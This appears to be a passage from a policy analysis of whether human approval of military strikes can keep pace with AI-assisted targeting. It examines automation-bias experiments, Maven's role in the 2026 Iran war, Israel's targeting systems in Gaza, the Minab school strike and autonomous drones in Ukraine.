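People did much worse in a drone-strike simulation described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which involved 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard or read a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

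The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their initial identifications had been right 72 percent of the time in the laboratory and 65 percent online, but after the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 54 and 41 percent. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, and the instructions had reminded them that errors could kill children.

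These participants could take as long as they liked over the final image. Extra time helped little because the image no longer contained the information they needed, so they could only weigh a shaky memory against a confident robot. The task was deliberately unlike real targeting, and the researchers did not recruit soldiers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often officers would give in. They do show that plenty of time doesn't stop people from giving in when they have nothing to check.

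Approval can also become a habit when most of the proposals are good. The review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describes an experiment with simulated armed drones in which operators came to accept "the usually correct proposals" automatically. At higher levels of automation, they attacked more objects that were not targets. People may not notice this habit in themselves. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, no participant mentioned blindly following the AI, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. But these were participants' written accounts of their own reasons, and someone who had deferred to the AI without noticing could have written the same.

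An experiment can isolate the effect of hurry only by varying how much time people have. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. Time pressure made participants rely more on the AI's answer and made their mistakes worse when the AI was wrong, but it did not make them fall for the AI's errors more often. Time pressure also sharply reduced accuracy when people worked alone, and reduced it less when they had the AI's help. A hurried officer with good software may therefore do better than one without it, but be more exposed to the software's worst errors. It is uncertain whether these findings apply to targeting.

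### How good a reviewer has to be

Both sides of the debate over approval cite findings like these, one to argue for dropping the hurried approval and the other to argue for slowing the flow of targets. Which side is right in a given case depends on what the review catches and what is lost by doing it.

As before, let p be the share of nominations that are correct. Suppose the review stops a share c of the wrong ones, but also rejects a share r of the good ones, and that a share d of the good targets escape while it goes on. The review is then worth having if

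(1 − p) × c × (cost of a wrong attack) > p × (r + d − r × d) × (cost of a miss).

Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of nominated targets are correct and reviewers reject 10 percent of the correct ones. Suppose also that a two-minute review catches 40 percent of the mistakes and a ten-minute review catches 90 percent. If the target is a launcher that stays in place for 30 minutes on average, either review is better than none once a wrong attack is more than about 7.5 times as bad as a missed launcher. Above that point, the ten-minute review is the better of the two, even though more launchers escape.

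The enemy will almost never move a supply depot during either review. For this target, the longer review is worthwhile once a wrong attack is about 2.2 times as bad as a miss, and the shorter one is worthwhile once it is about 4.8 times as bad. Even a reviewer who overlooks most mistakes can therefore be worth having.

The case for dropping approval is strongest when c is close to zero, because review then only causes delay and rejects good targets. The cadets' results are evidence against assuming that c is this low for trained people, at least when they can see the relevant features for themselves. The case for slowing down depends on c rising with extra time. Holbrook's experiment gives a reason to doubt that it always will, while the pathology study gives some support to the idea that relying on software is more dangerous when people are hurried.

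Armed forces could measure c directly by planting false nominations in an exercise and giving officers 20 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes to judge each one. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The information available to the officers would matter just as much as the time. An officer who sees only the software's marked image and confidence score may do little better with ten minutes than with 20 seconds. If the officer can also check the original footage and a second sensor, the extra minutes could be enough to find the mistake.

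## Gaza and Iran: where the tempo of the air campaigns came from

People who think war has become too fast for a human to approve each strike often cite Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In both campaigns, the attackers used software to find or rank targets and struck hundreds a day for weeks. They were working from lists they had drawn up themselves, so their pace supports the argument only if the enemy, or the kind of target, forced them to go that fast.

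### What Maven did in Iran

US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, used Maven Smart System to run its side of the Iran war. The software first collects data. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and the number has grown since. Computer-vision models then label possible targets in the imagery, and analysts check the labels.

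Anthropic's large language model, Claude, helps sort the results. Commanders ask for one kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and get a list ranked by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association. Maven then proposes a unit, munitions and a line of attack, and an officer orders the strike from the same screen. After the attack, the software reviews the damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

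The target list can therefore refill almost as fast as the force works through it. An official at the agency that analyses US satellite imagery told Bloomberg reporter Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast, and that language models had then made it five times as fast again.

CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That is plausible where the software only saves people from gathering data by hand. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early experiments with military AI reduced harm to civilians in Somalia. Those experiments used much older software, so they are weak evidence about Iran.

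The clearest case of seconds mattering in Iran was the delivery of intelligence to pilots, which had little to do with approving strikes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with getting intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A pilot flying towards a missile battery needs that intelligence at once, and can turn away without anyone authorising an attack.

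### Twenty people and a thousand decisions

The claim that 20 people with Maven matched a cell of 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It concerns Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised the whole process from finding a target to firing at it. The soldiers began with simulations and ended with live rounds against practice targets, while developers revised the software in 90-day cycles. Probasco's team interviewed corps members and contractors and watched one exercise, so the comparison probably comes from the people who built and used Maven.

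The two numbers may also not be directly comparable. Probasco gives the smaller one as the number of people in the corps's targeting cell, but writes that the Iraq-war cell "benefitted from" the larger number, which may include analysts and support staff outside the cell.

According to Probasco, Army leaders hoped that firing units could one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". This goal therefore includes decisions to reject a target. If every decision led to a strike, the units would hit 24,000 targets a day, about 24 times the American total for the first day in Iran.

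The exercises influenced the command that later fought the war. Gen. Michael Kurilla, who started them, went on to lead CENTCOM and introduced elements of Maven there, according to C4ISRNET. But there is no public evidence that CENTCOM's officers ever approved close to 1,000 strikes an hour.

### The pace in Iran, day by day

The table uses running totals that CENTCOM published during the war. The later ones come from successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), named after the American operation. The earlier ones come from IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* (2026), WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, Israel National News and Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. The last column shows the average rate of increase since the previous row.

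| Time since the start | Targets struck by US forces | Approximate daily rate since previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 | IANS |
| 48 hours | more than 1,250 | 250 | WDEF |
| just under 100 hours | nearly 2,000 | 350 | Israel National News |
| 10 days | more than 5,000 | 510 | Mobility Engineering Technology |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | 330 | CENTCOM |
| 29 days | more than 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
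| 38 days | more than 13,000 | 220 | CENTCOM |

CENTCOM rounded its totals, so the daily rates are approximate. They roughly fit a CSIS estimate, reported in *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), that the campaign settled into 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The average over all 38 days was about 340.

The famous figure of 1,000 targets a day describes only the first day. On the second, American forces struck roughly a quarter as many. At 500 targets a day and ten minutes for each judgement, four approvers on duty at any time could handle the average load, though they would need help when many targets came at once.

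CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven. According to Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), the US military said it had used roughly double the firepower of the first day of the 2003 Iraq war. Both claims could be true if each target received about a fifth as much firepower as in 2003. But Adm. Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, also called the American deployment the largest in the region in a generation, and more aircraft and launchers would have raised the total whatever software was used.

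Target totals also depend on how targets are counted. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* explains that a target could be a whole installation or a single launcher or radar. A base with a dozen buildings might therefore add either one target or a dozen to the total.

Other campaigns by the same forces are a better test of how much the software drives the pace. In 2025 the United States struck just over 1,000 Houthi targets in Yemen in 52 days, by Airwars' figures, or about 20 a day. CENTCOM already had Maven then. Israel struck about 75 targets a day in its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, and 500 on the first day of the 2026 war. The number of available aircraft and the size of the enemy explain some of these differences. Still, the same command fought at very different speeds with the same system, which suggests that the software allows a fast campaign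 without requiring one.

### Targets known for years and targets that appeared that day

Gen. Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that they emerged during the fighting, according to LatestLY. He said American forces had "immediately addressed" them. By that count, nearly 9,000 targets, or about 70 percent, were not dynamic.

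Spread evenly over 38 days, 4,000 dynamic targets come to one every 14 minutes. A single approver who spent ten minutes on each would be busy about three quarters of the time. The targets surely did not arrive evenly, and a group of launchers preparing to fire together could have required several decisions within minutes. But a small team would have ample time to judge the total.

Caine's total probably overstates how many targets were about to escape. A newly discovered depot may count as "dynamic" because it was not on the original list, even if it will stay in place for months. But some planned targets can move, as when an officer leaves a headquarters or a crew drives a launcher out of its shelter. The total therefore doesn't show how many targets would have disappeared during a ten-minute review.

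The White House's breakdown has the same limitation. Besides the industrial sites, it lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. Air defence targets can include fixed radars and missile batteries on trucks, while command-and-control targets range from concrete headquarters to vehicles with radios.

The first day's strikes on Iran depended more on planning than on finding targets quickly. Caine called the opening attack the culmination of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", IANS reported. Salvos of long-range weapons hit hundreds of "preplanned targets" in the first days, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. The first day's average of one target every 86 seconds therefore measures how often American forces struck, not how long anyone had to approve a strike.

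### Why so many on the first day

There were good military reasons to strike many targets at once. An attacker can surprise an enemy's whole air force or missile force only at the start. After the first explosions, commanders leave their offices, crews disperse their launchers, and ships put to sea. Caine said the first wave, aimed at command posts, missile sites, naval forces and intelligence facilities, was meant to "daze and confuse" the Iranians.

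Air defences add to the urgency because a surviving battery can shoot down later aircraft. Cooper described the priority as "shooting all the things that can shoot at us". Caine said the United States had established local air superiority by about 57 hours into the war.

None of this limited the time for checking beforehand, because the United States and Israel chose when to attack. Unless they had reason to fear that Iran was about to strike or discover the plan, they could have waited another week to verify the target list without losing surprise. But secrecy limits how many people can see a war plan, and a longer delay would increase the risk of a leak or a change in the targets.

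Surprise also doesn't explain the pace of the next five weeks. On 5 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the campaign was "accelerating, not decelerating", according to Airwars. On 10 March officials said in advance that the day's strikes would be the "most intense" yet. Iran was still firing missiles and drones, so attacks on launchers remained urgent. But a headquarters that can announce in the morning that it will strike more targets than on any previous day has a good deal of control over the number.

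Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the critics' case in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He says the US uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value military targets as possible, which leaves operators very little time to check each one. *Operation Epic Fury Update* (SOF News, 2026) records Hegseth's promise of "no stupid rules of engagement". That promise is consistent with leaders preferring fewer restraints, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target.

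O'Connor reports that by July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". This supports the critics, at least for buildings. If the supply of worthwhile targets was limited, slower checks in March would mostly have delayed strikes on targets that would still have been there later. The argument doesn't apply to launchers that were firing at American bases in March.

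Israel's attack on Hezbollah in Lebanon in September 2024 followed a similar pattern. The Israeli military announced 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours but only 280 on a day later that week. One would expect such a drop from a force using up a prepared list.

### Gaza and the end of the target shortage

The Israeli military did not publish daily totals for Gaza, but on 1 November 2023 it announced that it had struck 11,000 targets in 23 days. Airwars calculates this as 478 a day and calls it less than half the pace of the first four days in Iran, though its Iran figure combines American and Israeli targets. American forces alone averaged about 460 targets a day over the first 13 days in Iran, so the two campaigns look much more alike if each air force is counted separately.

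The Israeli magazine +972, which Airwars cites, attributes the pace of strikes in Gaza to a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel". According to the magazine, before October 2023 the Israeli air force had struck 100 to 200 targets a day until it had "no targets of military value left". Habsora then proposed targets quickly enough to sustain a much faster campaign. The magazine also reported that operators reviewed these proposals very briefly before a strike.

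On this account, the supply of targets had limited the tempo, and software removed the limit. Israel still had to strike some targets quickly, because Hamas was firing rockets into Israel and a launcher about to fire again leaves little time to decide. But such launchers would have been urgent without the software, and the extra targets it produced were not necessarily urgent.

The Lavender system marked people, while the Gospel marked mainly buildings. In an April 2024 investigation for +972, the journalist Yuval Abraham quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on a Lavender target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. They said they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

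The Israeli military rejected this description. It said it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. But such a requirement does not ensure that the examination takes longer than 20 seconds. The officers' anonymous accounts cannot establish how common such short checks were.

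If the officers are right, the enemy did not force the army to decide in 20 seconds. Abraham reported that the army often attacked the marked men at home, usually at night. Someone asleep at home is likely to stay there for hours, which leaves time to check who he is and who else is in the building. The army more likely hurried because the list was so long, since tens of thousands of names create a backlog even if none of them is urgent.

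### The school in Minab

On the morning of the first day of the Iran war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Schools Under Fire* (da Mata and Samimi, 2026) reports that twelve structures in a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound were also hit. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that these were highly accurate guided weapons and had not gone astray.

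Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Defense One put the total at 175. Da Mata and Samimi cite an Iranian figure of 156, and O'Connor gives the same total, including 120 children. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

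The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a banner at the site in September listed 120 students and 26 teachers and staff, and that three more children were missing and presumed dead. Most reports call the site a girls' school, but 73 of the 120 students listed were boys. The more recent counts are similar, and they include fewer children and more adults than state media reported.

By 11 March, a US official and another source had confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial inquiry pointed to an American strike, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology, according to the Arms Control Association.

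The Pentagon has been much slower to give a public explanation. A US official told CNN that investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April, but that the command wanted to examine the case further because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Other CNN sources said commanders had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. The official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

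Besides an old map, CNN's sources described repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform to verify old intelligence again. Senior officers ignored these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's summary of the sources' account, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, and describes flaws in the databases that supply target information.

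Maven's role is harder to establish. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general and former CENTCOM commander, said he believed a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes also reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

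*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. That claim is compatible with Bloomberg's report. If a database describes a school as part of a naval base, software can rank the building correctly by that description and still recommend a school as a target. But a better-designed system might have stopped the nomination until someone resolved the warnings. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven displayed those warnings clearly, or at all.

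### Whether more time would have spared the school

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed human error. It explains that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. A few more minutes at the final approval would probably have made little difference if the approver saw only the existing file.

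An analyst with time to make that comparison could well have caught the error. Newer images showed walls and a separate entrance, and public information identified the school. Together, these were good reason to stop the strike and ask, though the walls alone would not have proved that the building was a school. The building could not move, so the check would not have risked losing the target.

Checking the targets would have been manageable. If an analyst needed an hour per target to compare the images and search public records, 25 analysts could check 1,000 fixed targets in one 40-hour week. Software could reduce the work by flagging conflicts with public maps, an idea some targeting experts support, according to The Decoder.

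The hour of the attack also mattered. Human Rights Watch points out that a school could be expected to be full of children before midday. If the same missiles had struck at night, the classrooms would probably have been empty even if nobody had corrected the file. Commanders may have wanted to hit the compound in the first wave, before anyone could leave, but that was a reason to verify the target before the war began.

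More time would have helped only if someone had used it to question the file. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing practice can lead to the same mistakes faster. He also wants militaries to check the results after a strike. In the Minab case, CNN's sources said CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned, while commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran.

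## Ukraine: jamming, scarce operators and speed as separate reasons for autonomy

Writing for the Lieber Institute, Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has ended human approval of each strike. The argument rests largely on drones that finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots. These drones are now common, but with most of them a person picks the target before the link fails. Ukraine wants its drones to be more autonomous because of jamming, a shortage of pilots and the pace of the fighting, but only the pace supports the argument that war has become too fast for human approval.

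### From lock-on to impact

Many of the strike drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, explains how a pilot uses VGI-9, a popular guidance system for them. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area while monitoring the signal strength on a display. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, a cruise mode can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot finds a target and locks on, the software flies the drone into it. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example towards a tank's thinnest armour.

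The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a similar module that costs $50 to $100. The pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around a truck, and one algorithm tracks the truck while another flies the drone. By early 2025, drones could typically recognise and lock on to a target from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. An FPV drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 36 seconds.

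The pilot in this example has approved the strike, even if nobody can call it off afterwards, just as a gunner cannot call back a shell. The pilot has probably also seen the target more clearly than a gunner would. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones now account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). If that is roughly right, the move from artillery to drones has probably increased the share of strikes in which someone watches the target through a camera shortly before impact.

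But the pilot approved the attack based on the situation at lock-on, and a family car could pull up beside the truck in the next 36 seconds. Some systems can also lock on to people, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*. A targeted soldier may try to surrender. The pilot may be able to steer the drone away if the link still works, but if it doesn't, nobody can. Locking on from further out makes it easier to choose a target before jamming starts, but it also lengthens the time in which nobody can call off the attack.

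The software may also lose the target, for example in smoke. If it finds the same truck again, it is still carrying out the pilot's decision, but if it locks onto a similar truck nearby, it has selected a target that nobody approved. A force could prevent this by programming the drone to abort when it loses its lock for more than a moment, though some strikes would then fail.

Sometimes the software proposes the target. In Martyshchenko's *Знайшов* ("Found it"), an October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, a soldier says that a pilot may not see a target that the AI spots from a kilometre away and frames with a square. The pilot still has to approve the target, but many FPV drones send back grainy analogue video that may give the pilot little to check.

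### Lost links and the cable that keeps them

Jamming is the best-supported of the three reasons. Mex, a Ukrainian pilot, told Reuters in November 2025 that he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone would have taken 12 minutes to reach it. Mex therefore had plenty of time to decide, and needed the software because of signal interference.

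Russian forces often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres. A pilot who locks on from a kilometre away has chosen the target well before the drone reaches the jammed area, so this kind of jamming doesn't stop the pilot from approving the strike. Long-range jammers and hills are a bigger problem, because they can cut the link before the pilot has found a target.

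The commander of Ukraine's drone forces has said that friendly jamming frequently disrupts Ukrainian drones, according to CSIS. Better coordination between jammer crews and pilots would keep some drones connected to their pilots without more autonomy.

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming by unrolling a thin cable behind it. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can call off the attack at the last second. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* notes that these drones have trade-offs. The spool adds weight, which reduces the drone's range or the explosive it can carry. The cable can snag or break, and it may lead the enemy back to the crew. Each drone still needs a pilot, and the cable is far too short for strikes 100 kilometres behind the front.

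A pilot in Ukraine's 110th brigade told Euromaidan Press that he expected fibre-optic drones to become more common, and that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech". His preference suggests that slow decisions were not the main reason pilots lost targets, because a cable makes the link more reliable but does not speed up a human decision. AI guidance has spread since then, however. Trench Art dates its large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026.

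Ukraine's attacks deep inside Russia show even more clearly that autonomy can have little to do with speed. An operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone used against oil refineries, described receiving a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages for a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. These drones must cross a belt of electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide along the border, so they navigate partly by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images.

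In early 2025 a person mostly flew the Lyutyi drone's final approach by hand. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for that part of the flight. Because a refinery does not move, people can approve the attack days before launch.

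### Too few pilots

Ukraine is also short of drone operators. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week to attacks by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, and that frontline units have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. While still minister, Fedorov said Ukraine needed to get drone operators off the battlefield. The ultimate aim was full autonomy, but the near-term plan was to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, which would keep a person choosing the targets.

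Terminal guidance already lets the same number of pilots hit many more targets. Soldiers and manufacturers told CSIS that it raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent. These are estimates from interviews, some of them with companies that sell the systems. If they are roughly right, then at the midpoints of 15 and 75 percent, the average number of drones needed for each hit falls from nearly seven to about 1.3, and the same pilots could hit five times as many targets while still choosing every one.

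Flying an FPV drone by hand takes a lot of practice, while soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Someone who only confirms targets needs to recognise a Russian vehicle but doesn't need a pilot's reflexes. An army with too few pilots may therefore still have enough people to approve strikes.

Ukraine has also shown that it can take soldiers out of danger without letting machines choose whom to attack. In late 2025 its armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days. People controlled them from safer places and reloaded them every 48 hours.

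However, using fewer operators can leave each one too little time to approve strikes. Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets one operator manage dozens of drones, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, which summarises a New York Times report. If one person manages 24 drones and each finds a target during a half-hour flight, the operator has an average of 75 seconds per target, and less when several drones find targets at once. The army sets this pace by giving one person so many drones, and could slow it by assigning a second person to check targets. But a brigade at half strength may not have anyone to spare, so the argument that war is too fast for human approval has some force here.

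### Engagements that come too fast

Writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Kasapoglu describes the drone war as a battle "fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms". Carey describes overload among operators but gives no numbers for it.

The most concrete figure comes from Avengers, Ukrainian software that searches drone and camera video for Russian equipment and can identify up to 12,000 items a week. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may approve its findings without properly checking them. But 12,000 a week is one item every 50 seconds for the whole country. If each check took ten minutes, 12 people on duty at all times could just about check them all, and 17 would be busy about 70 percent of the time. Many detections may also be repeat sightings of the same vehicle, or of vehicles that nobody has a drone free to attack. Individual headquarters may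 well be overwhelmed, but the total doesn't show that people are unable to keep up.

Speed matters more for steering. The drone's signal can take two or three seconds to reach the pilot, and in that time a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has left. Software on the drone can correct for this much faster than a person can, but the pilot still chooses the truck. The need for fast steering is therefore a poor argument for letting software decide whom to attack.

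When an enemy FPV drone dives at a trench, the time to decide is too short. Soldiers who spot it 300 metres away have about 11 seconds. The Fourth Law plans to build sentry drones that would detect such an attacker, take off and ram it without waiting for human approval. People who would limit automatic fire to incoming missiles and drones could accept these sentry drones, since they are close-in defence.

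### Drones that choose their own targets

According to CSIS, the Ukrainian military often uses "autonomous" to mean simply "unmanned", or to describe a drone that can navigate or home in on a target by itself. Such a drone may still need a pilot to choose the target.

Some of the most specific evidence of a machine choosing its target comes from a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Stopping development is no longer possible", 2026) reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had selected its target using AI. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module and readable object-recognition software, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). The software is good evidence that the drone could pick out targets, but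 it does not by itself rule out that a pilot chose this one.

Russia's V2U drone also identifies and selects targets independently, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, which adds that Ukrainian forces intercepted one in October 2025. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded a drone that performs the whole mission autonomously, with the V2U coming closest, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements could be reconciled if the V2U can choose a target but still needs people for other parts of the mission.

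The best-known Ukrainian case is a reported test in mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, told New Scientist that ten drones flew to an area near Bakhmut with no connection to an operator and attacked what they found there. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Kokhanovskyy is the only source, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the government has not confirmed the test.

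If the account is accurate, someone approved an area and the machines selected whom to kill inside it. That would show this was technically possible two years ago, but not that speed made it necessary, since a pilot with a working link could easily have judged three or so targets.

Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an attack, according to UNITED24 Media. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid a strike in which the operator loses the link a kilometre from the target. Either a check before lock-on satisfies the rule, or units routinely break it.

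The risk of misidentification is a practical reason to keep a human check. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the 2025 CSIS paper and co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*, says in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that software once classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, told AP in 2026 that the goal was efficiency, not "100% autonomy".

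It is harder to tell how much newer drones do without a human. The Hornet, a fixed-wing drone with a range of about 150 kilometres, can classify and attack vehicles by itself in the last part of its flight, according to Channel 4 News' *How drones and AI are turning the tide in Ukraine war*. But StrategyPage's *AI Drones At War In Ukraine* (2026) says that the software in Ukraine's AI drones finds targets and an operator confirms them. Soldiers in the Khartia brigade say their Bumblebee drones work with or without a pilot, LB.ua reports. That could mean that the drones find and attack targets alone, or only that they finish an attack a pilot began.

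Swarms were further behind: in early 2025 Ukraine had tried them only in small experiments, and had none whose drones made decisions together. Pasika's dozens of drones per operator are a step in that direction, but in such a swarm the drones would also divide up targets among themselves. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Zelenskyy warned in October 2026 that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year, so he presumably did not think it was generally doing so already.

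### How much approval survives

Nobody has published a count of strikes that separates targets chosen by people from those chosen by software. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. The share has surely grown since, but in most of the systems described above a pilot still picks or confirms the target. The Cipher Brief calls full autonomy rare, and CSIS describes a typical FPV strike in which a commander decides to attack. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, also finds that drones still need "significant pilot involvement", though he writes mainly about American forces.

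Most strikes therefore probably still begin with a person choosing the target, and "effectively dead" is an overstatement. Carey is right that this approval can't be the only safeguard, because the person can't call off the strike if a car arrives after the link has failed. His conclusion is more plausible for drones like the Hornet than for those at the front. A drone looking for trucks 100 kilometres behind Russian lines is beyond the reach of a cable and may lose its radio link long before it finds a truck. Civilians use those roads too, so a drone that selects its own targets there is more likely to kill someone by mistake.

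## Whether faster strikes win wars and whether rivals force the pace

A force that could strike faster by dropping human approval doesn't necessarily have to drop it. People who say it must are relying on two further claims, that speed decides who wins and that rivals will let machines choose targets, which will force everyone else to do the same.

### Launchers and guns that move

The mobile missile launcher is the standard example of a target that escapes while people deliberate. In January 1991 Iraq began firing Scud missiles from trucks at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The missiles were too inaccurate to do much military damage, but every launcher that escaped mattered because American leaders feared that Israel would retaliate and that Arab states would then leave the coalition against Iraq.

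Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire a missile of this type. Iraqi crews had cut that to less than half an hour, and drove off straight afterwards. American aircrews circling over the likely launch areas sighted a mobile launcher 42 times, but could pick it out well enough to release a weapon only eight times. Quicker approval would not have helped with the other 34, because a launcher looked almost the same as an ordinary lorry on the aircraft's sensors. Iraq also used decoys, and a faster process might just have destroyed more of them. A declassified paper by the Defense Intelligence Agency describes a high number of apparently false targets among those attacked.

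Hiding worked again in Kosovo in 1999, according to *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002), a study for the research organisation RAND. The US Air Force still wanted to shorten the time from finding a target to hitting it. Vision of Humanity reports that in 2000 Gen. John Jumper, who ran its combat command, set a goal of "single-digit minutes" for targets that emerged during a fight.

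Launcher hunting has since improved greatly. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran was arguably the first to hit mobile launchers from the air on a large scale. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that drones carrying both cameras and small missiles do much of the hunting. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes how Iran hides its launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges, and how a crew that drives one out can be in mortal danger within minutes.

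Minutes matter in this kind of hunt, though approval takes less time when the same drone carries the camera and the missile. These targets were also a small share of the campaign's total. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) lists more than 450 ballistic missile targets among the 13,000 that American forces struck in Iran. That is an average of about 12 missile targets a day, which a few officers could have reviewed first.

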